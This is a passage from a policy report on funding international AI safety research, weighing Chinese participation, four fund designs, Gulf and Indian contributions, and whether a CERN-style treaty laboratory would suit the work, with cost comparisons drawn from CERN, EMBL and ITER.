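An AI accident in one country could harm people in every other. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year (an invented figure). The chance of at least one disaster is then about 4%. A safety method that halves the risk would cut this to about 3% if only the Americans used it and about 2% if both did, so Americans would gain as much from Chinese adoption as from their own.

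*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals for international agreements and finds similar reasoning behind them. Another argument for such agreements is that countries will probably have to cooperate to check whether others keep their promises, since the supply chain for AI chips crosses many borders.

But this argument is mainly about who uses safety methods, and a Chinese company can use a published method even if its government didn't help pay for it. China's membership would help only if it made Chinese companies more likely to adopt the methods. It might, because engineers tend to trust a method more when colleagues they know have worked on it, and Chinese researchers could find out early that a technique fails on Chinese models. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

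Joint research could also help in a crisis. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital network, US officials would need to know quickly whether it was an accident. An incident channel gives them someone to call, and years of joint research would mean they already knew that person's technical judgement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the related argument that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before anything goes wrong. But a fund is an expensive way to build that habit, and regular workshops might do nearly as well.

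### The case against

The most common objection to including China is that it would learn how to build more capable AI. For most open research this risk is modest, and Bucknall and colleagues rated it moderate at most in all of their four areas, even between rivals. Distillation does create a specific problem, because a researcher who tests a model 100,000 times ends up with 100,000 answers that a competitor could train on. A fund with Chinese members could reduce this risk by sharing scores and a small sample of answers instead of the full records.

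Legal limits may be harder to overcome. American export rules might prevent a fund from giving a laboratory in Beijing the same access to advanced chips as its other researchers. Congress has also barred NASA since 2011 from spending money on bilateral projects with China without special approval, and it could do the same to an AI fund. However, American export rules largely exempt research that scientists intend to publish, and China's draft rules exempt technology that is already public. Both therefore leave room for open research, but much less for work on unreleased models.

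Including rivals would probably slow decisions. The ISTC began operating two years after Baker and Yeltsin announced it, even though both sides badly wanted it. If a fund's members had to agree on every grant, any member could also block a project for reasons unrelated to its quality. Majority voting would prevent this but make the largest members less willing to join.

Membership could also give a government political cover. For $5 million a year, less than a large company may spend on a single training run, China could present itself as a leader in AI safety while its developers ignored the fund's results. The United States could do the same. A fund could make membership conditional on each country's main developers allowing outside tests, but governments that joined for political cover would be the least likely to accept that condition.

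A more immediate risk is that American companies might withdraw. OpenAI and Amazon may account for up to 39% of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and companies also control access to the models that researchers most want to study. They might not support a fund with a Chinese government seat on its board, or the US government might press them not to. The US government contributes nothing to the project, so no American public money is at risk.

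### Four ways to organise it

Under **full membership**, China would pay into the common account and vote on grants, and its researchers could apply for them. This would do the most to build trust and give Chinese developers a reason to use the results. It would also raise all the problems described above, and the present American government seems very unlikely to join such a fund.

**An allied core with open results** could start with Britain, Canada and Australia, which already support the Alignment Project. The fund would publish whatever was safe to publish, and Chinese developers would use the results without paying. Members should welcome this free-riding, though it is normally a problem for a fund, because a method that makes Chinese AI safer protects them too.

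The weakness of this design is that Chinese developers might ignore research that nobody in China helped to choose. Allied researchers could partly make up for this by testing their methods on Chinese models. Many of these are free to download, so the researchers would not need Beijing's permission. The fund could also pay to translate results and invite Chinese scientists to its conferences.

**Parallel national funding**, in which each country pays its own researchers to work on a few agreed questions, would require less trust than a common account. For example, an American team and a Chinese team could each develop and publish a method for finding hidden faults in a model, then try the other team's method on models in their own country. They could compare results without exchanging money, chips or model weights.

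Choosing the research questions should not be too difficult, since researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions met in Singapore in 2025 and drew up a list of priorities, the Singapore Consensus. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that isn't sensitive. This design has the usual drawbacks of separate national budgets, and either side could quietly stop paying.

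**A neutral host** would collect money from both sides and run the grants in a country that neither sees as hostile. The United States and the Soviet Union tried something like this in 1972, when they and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. Scientists from both blocs worked there on shared problems such as energy and pollution. The Reagan administration withdrew government support a decade later, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences kept up the country's membership, and the institute still exists.

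Singapore would be a plausible host for an AI fund, since it belongs to the international network of AI institutes and gives to both CEPI and the Pandemic Fund. Basing the fund in a neutral country would make membership easier to defend politically in both the United States and China. It would not solve the legal problem, because American export controls apply to American technology wherever it goes.

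| Design | Chinese adoption of methods | Contacts for a crisis | Risk of leaks | Legal and political obstacles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Most likely | Strong | Highest | Severe | Slow |
| Allied core, open results | Possible | Weak | Low | Few | Fast |
| Parallel funding | Fairly likely | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Neutral host | Fairly likely | Strong | Moderate | Considerable | Slow to set up |

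These ratings are rough judgements, but they support combining the allied core with parallel funding. The core could start soon and would not depend on US-China relations. The parallel agenda would add regular contact with Chinese researchers, and if it collapsed, the allied fund would continue. Full membership would become more attractive if the US and China first agreed on pre-release checks, because both would then need the same tests.

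### India and the Gulf states

Some countries that belong to neither camp have already paid into pooled funds. The United Arab Emirates was a founding contributor to the Pandemic Fund and also gave to the Nuclear Security Fund. India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa joined the Pandemic Fund after its launch, and India helped to found CEPI. Neither India nor Saudi Arabia is on the IAEA's list of donors for 2020–2024.

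The Gulf states could offer money and, increasingly, computing power. The United Arab Emirates is building one of the world's largest AI data centres with American partners, and computing time there would be a valuable in-kind contribution. But if the Emirates gave $100 million worth of computing time to a fund with $35 million in cash, researchers would start to favour projects that needed it. The fund could cap any one donor's share at, say, a quarter, and keep donors out of decisions on individual grants. It would also have to follow American conditions on who may use the chips.

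India's main contribution would be its many engineers and computer scientists. Salaries are lower there, so an average Alignment Project grant would pay for a bigger team in Bangalore than in Boston. India could join as Canada did, by paying only its own researchers.

Adding India and the Emirates would bring some of the benefits of wider membership with less of the risk. The fund would look less like a club of American allies, which might make its results easier for other countries to accept. It would still need to be careful with sensitive work, because the Emirates has close ties to both the United States and China. Neither country can replace China, because neither has a developer whose systems are close to the most advanced. But large data centres can be used to train dangerous models whoever owns them, so the other members have a reason to involve the Gulf states early.

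## Would a treaty laboratory like CERN suit AI safety research?

A treaty laboratory would employ its own scientists instead of awarding grants, and its members would be obliged to fund it every year. That would give AI safety research the steady income it lacks. But governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to share machines that none of them could afford alone, whereas safety researchers mostly lack things other than expensive machines. A full "CERN for AI" would therefore suit safety research poorly, although parts of the model are worth copying.

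### How CERN, EMBL and ITER get their money

According to CERN, its 25 member states owe it 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026 (a franc is worth slightly more than a euro). They pay in cash, in proportion to national income. CERN based members' 2018 dues on each country's average income from 2013 to 2015, so a recession lowered a member's bill only after a few years. CERN's governing council revised the method in December 2025.

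Dues made up 85% of CERN's revenue in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Germany pays 20.4% of the dues and Estonia 0.2%, yet each has one vote on the council.

Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) points out that members have no guarantee that CERN will spend their money in their own countries. Governments still care where the money goes, so CERN tracks how much each country's companies earn from its contracts. For the year to February 2027, CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes Germany and the United Kingdom, the two largest contributors, as "poorly balanced" for supply contracts, meaning that their companies have won less than the countries' dues would suggest.

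The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) uses much the same formula on a smaller scale. Nearly 30 members pay it somewhat more than €100 million a year, and much of the rest of its income comes from research grants. EMBL has six sites in five countries, so several governments can point to a laboratory in their own country.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, works very differently. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU, as host, bears about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. Members provide roughly 90% of their contributions as components rather than cash. Each member has an agency that orders parts from its own companies, so most of the money is spent domestically. The project credits each part at a value fixed in advance, and a member pays the difference if its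 part costs more than that.

### The bill for a €500 million laboratory

Suppose CERN's 25 members founded an AI safety laboratory with a budget of €500 million a year and divided the cost as they divide CERN's in 2026.

| Country | Share of CERN's 2026 dues | Annual dues to the AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44% | €102.2 million |
| United Kingdom | 15.07% | €75.4 million |
| France | 12.96% | €64.8 million |
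| Italy | 9.64% | €48.2 million |
| Spain | 7.01% | €35.1 million |

These five would owe €326 million, and the other 20 would owe €174 million. Britain's share would be about £63 million, nearly as much as it spends each year on its own AI Security Institute. The whole budget would be about 31 times the current average annual pooled funding for AI safety research.

Each member's dues would depend on which countries joined. Canada's economy is about as large as Italy's, so if Canada joined, everyone else's dues would fall by about 9% and Germany would owe €93 million. The American economy is roughly six times the size of Germany's. If the United States joined the original 25 instead, it would owe about €275 million and Germany only €46 million. The laboratory would then get more than half its income from one government, an even greater dependence than the one that left the IAEA short of cash.

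### What went wrong at ITER

ITER's founders expected to spend about €5 billion and start the reactor in 2016. The cost estimate has since passed €20 billion. In July 2024 the project's managers delayed the start of research to 2034 and said the new schedule would add another €5 billion.

Having members pay in components caused part of the trouble. They wanted experience with the most valuable technologies, so they divided single systems among several countries. Europe and South Korea each made sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot fuel, and engineers later found that the edges of some sections did not match closely enough to weld. Cooling pipes on another system had cracked. Repairing these defects took years.

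Building a reactor this way has the problem of a weakest-link good, because one late or badly made part can delay everyone else's. The central organisation could not simply switch to a better supplier, because the members' own agencies held the money and the contracts.

Other causes of ITER's problems had little to do with payment in kind. Nobody had built such a reactor before, the pandemic closed factories, and the French nuclear regulator halted part of the assembly in 2022. With cash dues, ITER might also have attracted fewer members, because some governments would probably not have joined without work for their own industries. The treaty also did not guarantee the cash that ITER did need. For 2008, the US Congress cut almost all the money requested for the American share.

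An AI laboratory would have less trouble with mismatched parts. Researchers can run most experiments in any modern data centre, so members could lend computing time without fitting anything together. A very large experiment is harder to divide because it works best in a single cluster of chips. Members would also have to agree on what an hour of computing is worth and lower that value as the chips aged.

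### CERN's steady income and its break with Russia

CERN charged its members 1,112 million Swiss francs in 2010. By 2025 the total was 1,227 million, according to CERN, and for 2026 it rose by less than half a percent. Five countries joined over this period. The 20 members of 2010 together pay about 6% more now than they did then, which is close to Swiss inflation.

Within that stable total, the formula changed how much each country pays. Greece has paid less since its debt crisis, and its contribution is now 42% below the 2010 level, while Poland, whose economy has grown quickly, pays 38% more. Frazier adds that CERN has accepted flexible payment from members in difficulty, and that some governments protect their dues by paying them from the foreign affairs budget. A member can still leave, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983.

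Despite its steady income, CERN ended 2025 with an accumulated budget deficit of 220 million francs, about 18% of a year's dues. It can sustain this deficit because, unlike a fund that depends on pledges, it knows roughly what its members will owe the next year.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the arrangement. Russia had never been a member, but Soviet and then Russian institutes had worked with CERN under formal agreements since 1967. The council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*. It then let its cooperation agreements with Belarus and Russia expire, as CERN had announced. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia in November 2024, more than two and a half years after the invasion.

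CERN and its partners covered the loss of Russia's funding and expected no delay. Russia had paid about 2.3 million francs a year, or 4.5% of the running costs of the experiments at CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. It had also promised 40 million francs for an upgrade, according to The Moscow Times (2024), or 50 million according to Physics Today (2024).

The people CERN lost were harder to replace than the money. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, though they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. Because the council cut ties with institutes rather than with Russian nationals, Russians employed elsewhere could stay, as World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* explains. Critics thought the break was incomplete because CERN kept working with an international institute near Moscow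 that gets nearly 80% of its budget from Russia, according to Physics Today.

Russia is still a full member of ITER. It makes parts that the other members could not easily replace, and in November 2022, nine months into the war in Ukraine, it shipped a large magnet to France. This is a reason for an AI laboratory to take cash from a rival, or from a government that might become one, rather than depend on it for the main computing cluster.

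CERN also has a cheaper associate membership for countries outside the core. India and Pakistan, which fought a brief conflict in 2025, are both associate members. For 2026, India owes 18.9 million francs and Pakistan owes 2.0 million.

### Which proposals are about safety?

People use "CERN for AI" for laboratories with nearly opposite purposes. The clearest safety proposal is the AI Safety Project, which Ho and colleagues sketched in 2023 and modelled on CERN and ITER. They wanted it to draw on companies and civil society, and it would not have to be a treaty organisation. It would publish results that matter for safety but could license other inventions to members, giving governments a reason to join.

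Frazier also wants international research on AI's risks, but doubts that a laboratory modelled on CERN would work. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbours with a clear purpose and little commercial or military interest in the results. Frazier thinks it more realistic to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings experts together to assess existing research and runs no experiments itself.

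The International AI Safety Report already does much of this for AI. The IPCC's funding is less encouraging. Frazier reports that only about 25 countries pay for the panel, and that in 2017 the United States withdrew $2 million, nearly half of the panel's annual operating costs.

Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposes a multilateral institute with a broader purpose. The United States and like-minded countries would jointly fund it, and it would have a laboratory at an American university. Its researchers would study AI in general, including applications and governance. Safety could be part of that work, but the institute would also exist to promote innovation and American leadership.

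*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan led from Oxford, is mainly a proposal to build models. Countries that have AI expertise but cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own would pool their computing, data and researchers to develop advanced AI that no foreign government or company could switch off. The plan calls for responsible development and presents this as a way to attract researchers, but it also lists stronger economies and armed forces among the benefits.

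Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and proposes an American-led organisation with a monopoly on developing AI that could do nearly all economically useful work. It distinguishes this from a CERN for safety. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Its author has since become more hesitant about the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

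| Proposal | Main purpose | Would it build the most advanced models? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Safety research | No |
| Risk research initiative (Frazier) | Identifying and assessing risks | No |
| Multilateral institute (Stanford HAI) | General AI research | Not its main aim |
| Multinational partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Building models | Yes |
| International AGI project (Forethought) | Building models under joint control | Yes |

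European plans are mostly for building AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres with public and private funding, and compared them to a CERN for AI. Abecassis and colleagues described a plan for five of these centres, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips, by 2027. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing programme so that it could support the centres. The centres are for training and running large models, and they would have no common scientific staff.

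A second European scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), looks more like a research institute. Its pilot began in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE is meant to connect existing groups that study advanced AI or use AI in other sciences, and safety is only part of that work. Neither scheme is based on a new treaty, and Europe does not appear to be preparing a treaty laboratory for AI safety.

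### Is a shared machine what researchers lack?

Particle physicists need one enormous collider, which even the richest country may decline to fund alone, so CERN's members had to share one or go without. In 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding a giant collider in Texas. Frazier suggests it did so partly because CERN was working on a similar machine at about an eighth of the cost.

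Governments considering an AI laboratory are in a different position, because private companies already own the largest machines. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and will cost $6.6 billion by 2028. If it bought nothing else, the €500 million laboratory could pay for about one such run at 2025 prices, or a twelfth of one at 2028 prices. AI chips also lose much of their value within several years, whereas the Large Hadron Collider has been in use since 2008 and CERN is upgrading it for many more years of work.

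Defenders can reasonably reply that a safety laboratory doesn't need to match the companies, because its researchers could do a lot with a few thousand chips and existing models. But this weakens the case for a treaty, since one rich government or a modest grant programme could pay for computing on that scale.

**Access to models** is a bigger obstacle. CERN owns its collider, but an AI safety laboratory would have to study other people's systems. Companies might fear that a visiting researcher would copy a model's weights or learn how they had trained it. Ho and colleagues answer that much of the work needs less access. Researchers can develop tests by sending a model questions over the internet. Interpretability research needs the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive model. The laboratory could also divide information among its staff so that few people saw everything.

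EMBL's work with Google DeepMind suggests that a treaty laboratory can make a useful agreement with an AI company. In 2021 they published a free database of protein structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold system. But those results reflected well on AlphaFold, and a safety laboratory would be looking for faults, so companies may be less willing to cooperate with it.

A treaty could help by committing its members to pass laws that give the laboratory's researchers access to models developed or sold in their countries. Most leading developers are American, so this would work best if the United States joined. If it didn't, the other members would have to make access a condition of selling AI in their markets, which the United States would probably oppose.

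**Staff** may be the scarcest resource. Hiring 300 alignment specialists for a new laboratory could merely move them from the companies and institutes where they work now. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both a company and the laboratory. This would keep them close to the newest systems but make the laboratory less independent. They also hope the laboratory's prestige and equipment would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety, as the Alignment Project tried to do with grants.

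CERN and EMBL both spread expertise across countries. About 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries take part in CERN's work, according to Frazier, and most remain employees of universities and institutes at home. EMBL limits most of its scientists to nine years, after which many take their skills back to a member state. An AI laboratory could likewise have a small permanent staff to run the computers and negotiate access to models, while governments sent their own researchers for a year or two.

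CERN also succeeded partly because several members closed national physics laboratories and moved the money and people to Geneva, which governments would find harder to copy. Britain has no obvious reason to do the same with its AI Security Institute, which it has spent three years building up. Safety research might not benefit from that much concentration anyway, since it needs many independent attempts.

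### Can a treaty keep up with AI?

CERN's treaty was quick by the standards of such agreements. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949. The *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* mentions the preparatory agreement that governments signed in February 1952. They signed the full convention in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954 (CERN, 2026).

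Other laboratories took far longer. EMBL started work under its treaty about 12 years after the first discussions in 1962. ITER grew out of a meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and its agreement came into force in 2007.

Even the pace at which CERN was set up looks slow for AI. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, it would rise nearly tenfold over the 31 months between CERN's preparatory agreement and its convention taking effect. The negotiators' plans for an AI laboratory's computing, and perhaps their list of research problems, would be out of date before the laboratory opened.

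According to Frazier, CERN's convention fixed the laboratory's purpose and funding method but left scientists wide discretion over the research, so new discoveries did not require a new treaty. An AI laboratory's founders could do the same by writing "preventing severe harm from advanced AI" into the treaty and letting a scientific council choose the projects.

Governments can also begin work on a laboratory before its treaty takes effect. The 1952 agreement gave CERN a provisional council, and workers broke ground near Geneva four months before the convention took effect. The science centre in Moscow also began work provisionally. A few governments could open a small AI laboratory under a simple contract and negotiate permanent dues while it operated.

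CEPI raised billions of dollars for vaccines without a treaty, so governments would have to ask what one would add to a laboratory. A treaty would legally require them to pay dues, give the laboratory a legal status independent of its host country, and possibly give it rights of access to models. These benefits are valuable if governments want the laboratory to last for decades, but much less so if the most important safety research has to happen in the next few years.

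Treaties also make membership slow to change. Under CERN's convention, existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one. If an AI laboratory copied this rule, any member government could keep out a country whose developers had become important.

### How a safety laboratory could end up building models

A safety laboratory would have most of what it takes to develop advanced AI: chips, skilled engineers and knowledge of how leading systems work. It could gradually become a developer itself. Researchers might start by training small models to test a safety method, then train larger ones to check that it still works, and become good at training them. A member that pays €100 million a year might then ask why its hospitals and companies can't use the results.

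This kind of pressure exists even at CERN, which tracks what each country's companies earn. CERN's convention forbids work for military purposes. Members find this rule easy to keep because, as Frazier notes, particle collisions have little connection with weapons. The rule would be much harder for an AI laboratory's members to keep, since their armed forces already want the technology.

Supporters of joint model-building don't see this change as a failure. Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership committed to trustworthy AI to attract good researchers and push companies to improve. A laboratory that built its own models could also study every stage of training without a company's permission. That would solve the access problem, but it would also add another developer to the race, backed by governments anxious not to fall behind.

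Governments that wanted only safety research could put limits in the treaty. Frazier suggests ruling out commercial research from the start. The founders could also cap the computing used to train any one model. Forethought's draft treaty does this for members that want to train models outside the joint project, with a threshold of 10^27 arithmetic operations that the organisation can change.

A fixed cap would weaken as training methods improved. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates that Ho and colleagues cited in 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't affect a cap on operations, but the rest comes from methods that need fewer operations to reach the same performance. If better methods halved the operations needed each year, then after six years the laboratory could stay under the same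 cap and train a model that would have needed 64 times as many operations at the start. The cap would therefore have to fall over time, but members that had come to value the laboratory's models could vote to leave it unchanged.

The size of the budget may be a more reliable limit. If it matched EMBL's, about €100 million a year, Britain would owe €15 million and Germany €20 million under CERN's formula. The whole budget would pay for a few hundred researchers and a useful amount of computing, but would fall far short of the cost of a leading model.
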